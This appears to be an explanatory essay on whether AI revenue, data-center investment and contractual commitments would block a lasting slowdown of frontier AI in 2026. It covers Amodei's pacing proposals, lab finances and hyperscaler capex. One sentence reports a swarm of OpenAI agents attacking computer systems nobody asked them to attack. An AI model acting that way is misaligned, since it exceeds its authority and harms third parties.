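# AI revenue, investment and market exposure as obstacles to a lasting slowdown

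## What a lasting AI slowdown would mean and why money is thought to prevent it

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast the most capable AI systems improve. Governments could impose one by law or treaty, or the companies that build the systems could agree to one among themselves. Supporters mostly want more time to learn how new models behave, to secure them, and to let public institutions catch up. Many who doubt that a slowdown could last point to money. They expect cloud companies, chipmakers, shareholders and lenders, who all have a financial stake in AI's continued growth, to block any serious limit or weaken it later. Dario Amodei called this "the trap" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies the money goes to, and by September he was asking for a slowdown himself.

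### Slowdown, pause, lasting slowdown

A pause is the strong form of a slowdown, in which developers stop training more capable systems for a period. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, describes a conditional version in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test triggers a pause.

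People in 2026 use milder language, such as "pacing the frontier". AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses the phrase to mean controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. Pacing could last weeks or years, and it could apply in one country or in all of them.

A lasting slowdown stays in force for years and survives attempts to weaken or repeal it. Whether AI can be slowed depends on whether anyone can enact a limit, whether the limit can survive, and how strict it can be. A legislature might pass a tough law in the weeks after an alarming incident, when few people want to oppose it, and then spend three years granting exemptions, raising thresholds and underfunding inspectors. A mild rule might stay on the books for decades because nobody loses enough to fight it. A stricter limit tends to be harder to keep in force, since it usually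 costs somebody more. The claim that AI is "too valuable to slow" could therefore be true of a ten-year halt but false of a three-month gap between model generations.

### Who pays whom

Frontier labs train the most capable models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Hyperscalers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, run very large data centers for themselves and for cloud customers. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips and often borrow heavily to buy them. Nvidia designs most of the chips and pays the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Banks, bond investors and private credit funds lend money for the data centers and chips. Some firms have several of these roles. Alphabet, for example, owns Google DeepMind, rents out computing power and designs its own chips.

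Suppose a software company pays Anthropic a dollar to use its model Claude. Anthropic spends a large part of that dollar on computing power, which it rents from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. The cloud company spends its share on electricity, buildings, interest and more chips. The chipmaker pays the factory that makes the chips and keeps what is left.

Payments eventually follow that order, but most of the spending happens before customers pay. A cloud company has to arrange chips and power well ahead, so it spends based on what it expects labs to pay, and the labs sign contracts based on what they expect their own customers to pay. Money also flows from cloud companies to labs. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, and the labs are large customers of their investors' clouds.

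A slowdown would therefore affect these companies quite differently. A lab with a good model can keep selling it, while Nvidia depends on new orders. A lender wants its loan repaid and hardly cares whether the data center runs this year's model or last year's, as long as someone rents the chips.

The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to training or inference. In training, a developer runs a huge number of chips for weeks or months to set a model's internal parameters. Inference is running the finished model for users, which takes a little computation for each question or task. Customers pay for inference. A law that stopped all training of more capable systems would leave today's models on sale. It would also free some chips to serve them because, as Amodei noted in January, a developer can repurpose the resources that trained a model to run millions of copies of it.

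A limit on training would leave current income alone but reduce the income expected in three years, which share prices and long contracts depend on. Investors and lenders have paid for growth, and they expect much of it to come from models that can do work today's models can't. Training and inference have also become harder to separate, because labs now use finished models to help build the next ones. That work is inference even though nobody outside the company buys it, so a rule that covered only training runs wouldn't cover it.

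### The argument from money

Amodei made two separate claims in January. One is that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable". His reasons are mostly about rivalry. He argued that the method for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democratic world held back, authoritarian states would carry on. He saw no way to persuade them to do otherwise, given AI's economic and military value and the lack of any means of enforcement. Money is secondary in this argument, most of which would still hold if AI were a purely military technology.

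Amodei's other claim, the trap, concerns much gentler measures. Anthropic had lobbied for chip export controls and what he called judicious regulation, and US policymakers had largely rejected both. He blamed the money at stake, "literally trillions of dollars per year", and concluded that civilization would find it very difficult to put any restraint on AI.

Spelled out in its strongest form, the argument from economic scale needs four premises:

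1. The owners of AI capture, or expect to capture, an enormous income from it.
2. A slowdown would take away a large part of that income.
3. Those who stand to lose will organize against it, and will put more money and attention into the fight than the much larger public that would gain a little safety each.
4. Opposition of this kind defeats restrictions, or lets them through and then erodes them.

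Amodei put rough numbers on the first premise. If AI systems come to outperform Nobel laureates across most fields, he thought it no great stretch to imagine the AI, chip and application companies taking in about $3 trillion a year and being worth about $30 trillion combined. He also extended the third premise, arguing that the government has its own reasons to want data center construction to continue, because data centers already account for a substantial fraction of US economic growth. He saw the effects in technology companies' reluctance to criticize the government and in the government's support for what he called extreme anti-regulatory policies. If he is right, supporters of a slowdown can't count on the government to resist the industry.

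The second premise gets the least attention, and Amodei did not argue for it. It is obviously true of a halt to all AI activity and partly true of a limit on training, for the reasons above, but it may be close to false for a short delay between model generations. A lab that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors. If a common rule binds every competitor, the same lab may lose rather little, and it saves the cost of the next training run. This rivalry gives labs a reason to want a rule that covers everyone, which is roughly the opposite of what the third premise implies. A chipmaker has no similar saving to offset its losses if the rule reduces orders.

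The record on the fourth premise was already mixed when Amodei wrote. The federal government had rejected the measures he wanted, but legislators in California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make frontier developers disclose their safety procedures. Disclosure puts little burden on developers, so these laws are decent evidence that mild rules can pass. They are far too recent to show much about whether such rules survive.

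There is also some reason to discount Amodei's confidence. Elsewhere in the same essay, he warns against treating a tidy argument about incentives as proof, because people who reason that way about AI systems keep getting surprised. His argument about the trap is of the same kind, applied to legislatures. Quartz also read the essay as a positioning statement from the head of a company with a share in the trillions it describes. He could still be right, but a chief executive's word can't settle the question, so the argument needs support from actual sums of money and political fights.

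### What people proposed in 2026

Amodei's position changed in steps over the year. In June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency was no longer enough and called for rules similar to those for airliners. Models above a computing-power threshold would have to undergo outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He added that more aggressive measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay and promised it substantial financial backing, which shows that organized money can support either side of this question.

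A power to block releases restricts sales but not training, so a lab may pay to train a model and then be unable to offer it to customers. A training limit restricts the development of new models without directly stopping labs from selling the ones they already have.

In July employees of the frontier labs published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later reached 1,171. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They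 did not ask for limits on training, releases or chips, so someone who thinks a slowdown is premature could also sign.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed three steps. First, each lab would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, and a White House accord has since encouraged it across the industry. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models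 reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

Two of his main competitors responded warmly. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reported that Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was considering slowing down. These responses seem to count against the third premise, which implies that these men would be organizing the opposition. But an approving post doesn't commit a company to anything. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell its shares to the public, and a company in the lead has less to fear from a rule that slows everyone.

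By the end of November, the September plan for pacing AI development had specific numbers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a small version of this limit. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters, wrote that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and noted that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50 when he ought to stop.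 After seeing the 14-day limit, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, revised the driver's reduced speed to 85 km/h.

The November essay also addresses whether strict state laws would survive. A weak federal law can override them, which lawyers call preemption. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks that any federal bill serve mainly as a floor, with states free to go further in most areas.

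Between January and November he went from thinking a substantial slowdown untenable to thinking some slowdown necessary, though a reader judging by the 14 days might say the slowdown he has in mind was never substantial. In January he allowed for a "slight moderation" in pace, made possible by denying chips to autocracies, and in November he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The two reasons he gave in September for changing his mind are both about danger, and neither is a reason to think that the trap has loosened. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

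None of these proposals would cap how many chips an American company may buy. The only chip limits Amodei supports are export controls, which apply to foreign buyers. The chip industry seems to have concluded that the proposals would do little to reduce demand. In *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* (Liu, 2026), industry sources said demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep rising. *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that market watchers expected chip shares to dip but the long-term effect to be limited.

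Leaving chips out makes a slowdown cheaper for the companies along the payment chain, and so probably easier to enact. It may also make a slowdown harder to keep, because every data center that opens while the limit is in force adds an owner and a lender who would like it lifted. Leaving chips out also did not win the chipmakers' support. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that within days of the September essay Nvidia's chief executive argued against any slowing and advised people to "run as fast as you can". Amodei's plan would not have restricted Nvidia's chip sales in the United States, so Nvidia's chief executive was most likely thinking of the orders that faster progress would bring.

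## What frontier labs earn and what a slowdown would cost them

Nvidia's orders depend on growth in what customers pay for AI. Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At the end of November, OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year. A training limit would not cut this income at first, but it would reduce the labs' growth, and they have already signed contracts that they can pay for only if they grow.

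### The latest accounts

Anthropic's figures are firmer than OpenAI's because the company had to disclose its finances before listing its shares in November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2, includes unaudited results for the third quarter. Revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% from the first to the second, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth also slowed in dollars, with Anthropic adding about $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third.

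Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's two main reasons. It rented $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and it took $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was a non-cash charge on notes that convert into shares. Anthropic had to record a bigger liability for the notes as their value rose.

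Anthropic's accounting method also raises its reported revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud, Anthropic books the whole bill as revenue and the cloud company's cut as a sales and marketing cost, as Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. A lab that booked only its own share would report less revenue for the same sales.

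OpenAI is private, and its figures come mostly from leaks. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that annualized revenue had been flat for two months and was about 20% below the company's internal expectations. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates annualized revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the figure combines income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data, so the $50 billion in annualized revenue is partly a forecast.

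OpenAI's actual quarterly revenue was lower. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as 1.7 times OpenAI's, which puts OpenAI's at about $10 billion, or $40 billion a year. This is compatible with the higher figure because OpenAI grew by nearly 50% that quarter, so its sales rate at the end of September would have been well above the quarter's average.

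OpenAI's losses are also much larger. Landymore put its latest quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion. If that figure and the $10 billion refer to the same quarter, the company spent more than two dollars for each dollar it took in. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it planned at the start of the year.

### Forecasts of lab revenue

The cost of a slowdown to labs is the difference between what they would have earned without it and what they earn under it. This is hard to estimate because lab revenue has been hard to predict. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had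 reached $100 billion by July.

Todd found that company leaders had slightly overestimated revenue, and OpenAI has since provided another example. In October the press reported that OpenAI expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, but in late November it was $20 billion short of that. Estimates of the cost of a slowdown would have been too low if they relied on outside forecasts made in 2025, and probably too high if they relied on OpenAI's October forecast.

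If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter for a year, the company would miss out on about $30 billion compared with growth of 15% a quarter, or about $127 billion compared with continued growth of 47% a quarter. The higher figure is unlikely because Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline. Both figures count only missed growth and assume that customers keep spending as much as before.

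### Who pays, and for what

Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about $13.1 billion of it from enterprise customers who pay by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million.

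Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid earlier, usually a year before. Those customers now pay roughly nine times as much, so much of Anthropic's growth has come from existing customers using Claude more. They can also cut back quickly, since many contracts let them reduce usage or leave with little or no notice.

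Coding is the best-documented use. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, reached $2.5 billion of annualized revenue by February 2026. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) credited it with 54% of the enterprise coding market. Businesses also use Claude for accounting and other office work.

OpenAI depends more on consumers than Anthropic does. It announced on December 2 that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. Subscribers who pay a flat monthly fee hardly notice token prices, so their fees are probably less exposed to a price war than Anthropic's usage fees. Advertising brings in about $3 billion a year, or 6% of OpenAI's revenue, and the company told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

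### How long an older model keeps earning

A lab under a training limit would have to rely on its existing models for revenue, and one figure suggests it would struggle. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, reads the company's filing as showing that more than 80% of its revenue comes from models six months old or less. Taken at face value, that would mean a model loses most of its earning power within six months.

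But the figure mostly measures the effect of labs replacing their own models. When Anthropic releases a better Claude, its customers switch to it and the old model's income falls. If no new model arrived, many of those customers would presumably keep paying for the old one. Finding out how much an older model earns without a successor requires a case in which a lab failed to improve its product for a while.

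In *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*, the data vendor TickerTrends (2026) estimated that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 13.4% in the four weeks around the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but 1.9% between October 2 and November 25. (Its estimates of total annualized revenue are higher than the reported $50 billion.) OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on November 17, and it disappointed many early users. It accounted for 5.9% of spending through the API, which other companies' software uses to call a model, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Most API customers seem to have stayed on older models or switched to other providers.

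Revenue had been flat for more than six weeks before GPT-6.2 came out, though press reports partly blame that model for the stall. The rise that followed GPT-6 had faded within about a month. Revenue did not fall, even though Anthropic and Google released strong models in November. A shared slowdown would put less pressure on revenue, because competitors would hold back too. But two months of stable revenue can't show what would happen over two years.

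Anthropic had a milder version of the same trouble. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker third quarter largely to users liking its models less than OpenAI's. The company still grew 47%. Both cases suggest that when a lab lacks a convincing new model, its growth slows first, while its existing income holds up fairly well for at least a quarter.

Running existing models also costs much less than developing new ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The $2.4 billion excludes the cloud companies' cut, so the full cost of serving customers is higher. Even so, a lab that only sold finished models could be very profitable for as long as its prices held.

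Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI speed up its own research, and says the company tells investors it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore restrict what his company presents as the source of its future income. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will not limit its pace unless the whole industry does.

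### Prices when the frontier stands still

A slowdown could shrink labs' existing income because competitors would catch up. A lab can charge much more than its computing costs as long as its model does work that cheaper models cannot. Some of those cheaper models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the parameters and anyone may run the model. Once an open-weight model does a job well enough, every cloud company can offer it, and competition pushes the price down toward the cost of chips and electricity. Labs have so far avoided this by releasing better models, which a slowdown would prevent or delay.

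Frontier labs do not have a long lead over open-weight models. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. He put Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind.

If the leaders stopped completely and Kimi's developer kept its pace, Kimi would catch up in about three months. It would take six months if the leaders continued at half speed, and thirty months if they slowed by only a tenth. Each figure is the current lag divided by the fraction of their pace that the leaders give up. These estimates are rough because Raschka worked from benchmark scores, which may miss qualities that businesses pay for, and because developers who learn from the leaders' models would probably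 slow down when the leaders did.

An international limit would stop Chinese and open-weight developers from overtaking a lab already at the permitted level, but it would do much less to stop them from catching up. This weakens the argument that a lab would lose little as long as every competitor had to obey the same limit.

Falling prices do not always reduce revenue, because customers buy more tokens when they get cheaper. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to $68 billion a year. In a hypothetical case where prices halve and volume grows 60%, revenue would be 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 of what it was, or about $54 billion a year. If prices halve, volume has to double for revenue to hold steady.

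Some evidence suggests that volume would grow by more than that. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy*, which summarizes research by the newsletter Exponential View, reports that each 10% drop in token prices raises usage by 12% to 18%. Revenue rises if usage grows by more than about 11% per drop, so it would rise across that whole range. Halving prices takes about 6.6 successive 10% drops, and compounding the usage response over them gives the results below.

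| Assumption when prices halve | Change in the lab's volume | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Invented example | +60% | $54 billion |
| Break-even | +100% | $68 billion |
| Low end of CFA UK's range | +111% | $72 billion |
| High end of CFA UK's range | +197% | $101 billion |
| Low end, but the lab loses a quarter of its market share | +58% | $54 billion |

The last row is probably the most realistic if the frontier is frozen. CFA UK's range is for total usage, but a single lab gets only a share of that, and its share should shrink as cheaper models become just as good. The response could also be measured only while models were improving, so some of the extra usage may have come from new abilities that a slowdown would prevent. But there may be years of unmet demand for today's models among businesses that have barely begun to use them.

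Customers may also be slow to leave. PitchBook argued in June that Claude Code's place in customers' software pipelines protected Anthropic more than any lead on benchmarks did. But Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, stressed how directly Anthropic's usage fees are exposed to falling token prices. Contractual discounts and price cuts on new model versions took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters. That loss was small compared with the growth in usage, and it happened while Anthropic could still offer customers something new.

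### Bills that assume growth

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the part due within twelve months at $70 billion.

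If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion over a year and owe $70 billion for computing, before paying its staff. Its customers have committed to very little future spending. Kahn puts revenue under contract but not yet earned at about $10.8 billion in June. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

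Anthropic would not run out of money quickly, because it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its share sale raised about $81 billion more. Whether it could keep paying after that would depend largely on when the remaining $825 billion falls due. Spread evenly over ten years, it would come to about $83 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current revenue. Over nineteen years, it would be about $43 billion a year, which a lab with stable sales and a small research budget might be able to pay.

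OpenAI is less able to absorb a slowdown. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that the company holds $130 billion, which would last just under three years at its 2026 rate of spending. OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, and a long stall would increase that amount if the plan assumes rising revenue. Investors have already become harder to persuade. OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by November 6.

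A training limit would let labs save on research, but only where they can get out of their computing contracts. Short-term rentals are the easiest to drop. In the third quarter, they cost Anthropic nearly nine times its operating loss, though some of that capacity probably serves customers. Under long contracts, a lab would have to find other uses for the chips, sublet them or renegotiate with suppliers, some of whom are also its shareholders.

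The harm a limit would do to a lab therefore depends on how much warning the lab gets. If a government announced a limit well in advance, labs could sign smaller contracts and would mainly lose growth they had hoped for. A limit without warning could leave them unable to pay for capacity they had already ordered. Labs keep ordering more. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between its first filing and the amended one.

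## Data-center spending and how much of it could be stopped

Google has to build much of the capacity that Anthropic has promised to rent, and other cloud companies have to do the same for their own large customers. Together, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, known as capital expenditure (capex). How much a slowdown would hurt them depends partly on how much of that money they could still hold back.

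### What the four companies spend

In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts the four companies' third-quarter capex at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. All four companies' plans for 2026 are higher than they were in January, although Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late.

| Company | 2026 plan, January | 2026 plan, October | Third-quarter capex | Change on a year earlier |
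|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | $78.7 billion | +118% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | $51.4 billion | +114% |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | $45.2 billion | +30% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | $34.9 billion | +80% |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | $210 billion | +84% |

The companies' own accounts support these figures. Alphabet (2026) reported $80.6 billion of capex for the first half of the year, and adding the third quarter gives $132 billion, which matches Fitzgerald's running total. EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) lists the same four forecasts. Amazon's figure is the least clear. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's call with investors, gives $75.9 billion for the quarter. The gap is probably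 finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Amazon's total also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026), and Fitzgerald attributes only $51.1 billion of it to the cloud business.

Capex now takes most of the cash these companies generate. Their combined twelve-month free cash flow, the cash from operations left after capex, fell 70% in a year, from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion over that period, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026), but its free cash flow was still negative $42.4 billion. Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet's third-quarter capex was 121% of its operating cash flow. Alphabet covered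 the gap by selling bonds and new shares. Microsoft was the only one of the four with positive free cash flow that quarter.

None of the four has given a dollar figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion, "barring some serious 'pacing' of the AI market". The fund manager Vanguard reports a consensus forecast that hyperscalers will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027, up from $777 billion in 2026, with hardly any growth after that through 2030. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine companies, including Oracle and four Chinese ones, will spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

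The four companies' 2026 spending equals roughly 2.4% of US GDP, which is about $31 trillion. Domestic spending alone is a bit lower, because some of the money goes to data centers abroad.

### What the spending adds to US growth

*An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, by economist Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a Washington think tank, concludes that AI spending was not, or not yet, the only thing keeping the US out of recession. People began to claim otherwise when growth was weak in early 2025.

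Bivens started with the parts of GDP that AI might push up: data center and power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development. Together they make up about 7.7% of GDP, and in the first half of 2025 they added 0.76 percentage points to growth. But the same categories had added about 0.4 points in an average year between 2007 and 2019. He therefore credits AI with at most the extra 0.35 points or so.

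Imports reduce the effect further. When a cloud company buys a $1 million server made in Taiwan, statisticians add $1 million to US investment and subtract $1 million for the import, so the purchase adds nothing to US GDP. Bivens thinks a third or more of the equipment, by value, could easily be imported. If imports account for a third of the extra 0.35 points, about 0.23 points remain. Without either adjustment, the same data would give an effect of 0.76 points, about three times as large.

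Published estimates differ for other reasons too. Journalists often report plans as if they were spending. For example, Meta's plan to spend $600 billion in the United States covers several years. Some AI equipment also replaces computers that companies would otherwise have bought. Bivens can get close to a full percentage point only by rounding up aggressively and including the extra spending of households whose shares have risen.

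His figures are for early 2025, and capex has grown much larger since. Vanguard's totals imply an increase of $361 billion between 2025 and 2026, equal to about 1.2% of US GDP. That would add about 0.8 points to growth if a third of it were imported, and about 0.4 if two thirds were. These estimates are probably high, because growth figures exclude price rises and some of the extra money is paying for more expensive memory chips. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reports that Microsoft's finance chief mentioned higher memory and storage costs when she explained the company's third-quarter capex.

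If American companies ordered fewer chips, Taiwan and other exporters would bear part of the loss. *AI and the global economy*, a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) bulletin by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, finds that the AI boom is boosting trade, with effects that differ across countries.

Investment adds to growth only if companies invest more than they did the year before. If Vanguard's consensus is right and capex levels off after 2027, that spending will add very little to US growth by 2028 or 2029, even if nobody slows AI down. So a politician who defends the build-out because it adds to growth is relying on a boost that forecasters already expect to fade.

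A sharp cut would be more serious. If the four companies halved their spending within a year, US GDP would be about 0.8% lower, assuming that a third of the spending goes on imports and ignoring knock-on effects. The US economy grew 2.2% in 2025. Bivens also found that business investment outside the AI-related categories was already shrinking, so there might be little else to offset the cut.

### Spent, promised and still avoidable

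The companies could not easily cut that fast, because they have already spent much of the money or signed contracts to spend it. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' capex to date at more than $2 trillion. A slowdown cannot recover that money, so having spent it gives them little reason to oppose a limit on buying more chips, but a strong reason to oppose limits on using the chips they own.

Some of the money already spent has gone into unfinished projects. At the end of June, Alphabet had $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service, compared with $304.3 billion in service before depreciation. A half-built data center earns nothing, and finishing it costs less than starting a new one. Owners would presumably ask legislatures to let them finish these projects, and legislatures often grant such requests.

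Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September, according to its quarterly report, cited by Rijo (2026) in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. It had signed another $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had yet to start. Most of the purchase commitments are supply agreements for computing hardware, which Alphabet generally expects to fulfill through 2030. Its energy contracts run for up to 26 years and usually require it to pay for a minimum amount of power, even if it doesn't use it. The total also includes video rights, so not all of it is for AI.

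In the June filing, Alphabet's commitments totaled $811.0 billion, of which about $200.7 billion was due within a year. If Alphabet keeps spending at the rate its guidance implies for the fourth quarter, its capex over that year will be about $255 billion. The amount due equals nearly four fifths of that, but the share of capex under contract is lower because the commitments also include electricity, video rights and hardware that Alphabet sells to others.

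The remaining $610 billion comes to about $174 billion a year if spread over the three and a half years to the end of 2030. That is also an overestimate, since some payments fall due after 2030, but it is not far below the roughly $200 billion that Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. Alphabet seems to have promised its suppliers that it will keep spending at something like its current pace for the rest of the decade, and the spending it could most easily withhold is growth beyond that.

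Companies could avoid some of the spending they have committed to. Alphabet notes that its obligations may change with the timing of deliveries, which suggests that it could spread some orders over more years. It could also pay to get out of a contract or resell the equipment. A law that banned the purchases might release buyers from some contracts, and the chipmakers would then bear the loss.

The commitments are growing much faster than Alphabet is fulfilling them. They rose by $113.4 billion between June and September, more than twice the company's capex in that period. Each quarter without a limit makes a later one more expensive to impose. Advance warning would help labs, but it could lead cloud companies to commit to more spending. If the limit exempted existing orders, they would have a strong reason to place as many as possible before it took effect.

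The cloud companies have also signed contracts with customers that should help pay for this spending. Rijo puts Alphabet's backlog of contracted revenue at $567.7 billion. Amazon's is $578 billion, according to 鲍, and Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release gives $677 billion for its commercial customers. Part of this revenue depends on the labs. Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud, for example, equals about a fifth of Alphabet's backlog. If a slowdown left labs unable to pay, Alphabet would still owe its suppliers, though it could use some of the chips for its own search and video businesses.

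### How capacity would shrink if buying stopped

If all the hyperscalers stopped buying equipment at the end of 2026, the cost of earlier purchases would still appear in their accounts for years, because accountants spread an asset's cost over its useful life. Alphabet's finance chief said that about 65% of the company's third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

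A company that had bought the same amount of equipment every year would retire a sixth of its servers each year. But hyperscalers have bought most of their servers recently, so they would retire fewer at first. The last column below is based on Vanguard's annual capex totals for 2021 to 2026, assuming that servers made up a constant share of spending and that each year's purchases last exactly six years.

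| End of year | Servers left, if bought evenly | Servers left, given actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 83% | 93% |
| 2028 | 67% | 85% |
| 2029 | 50% | 76% |
| 2030 | 33% | 64% |
| 2031 | 17% | 41% |
| 2032 | 0% | 0% |

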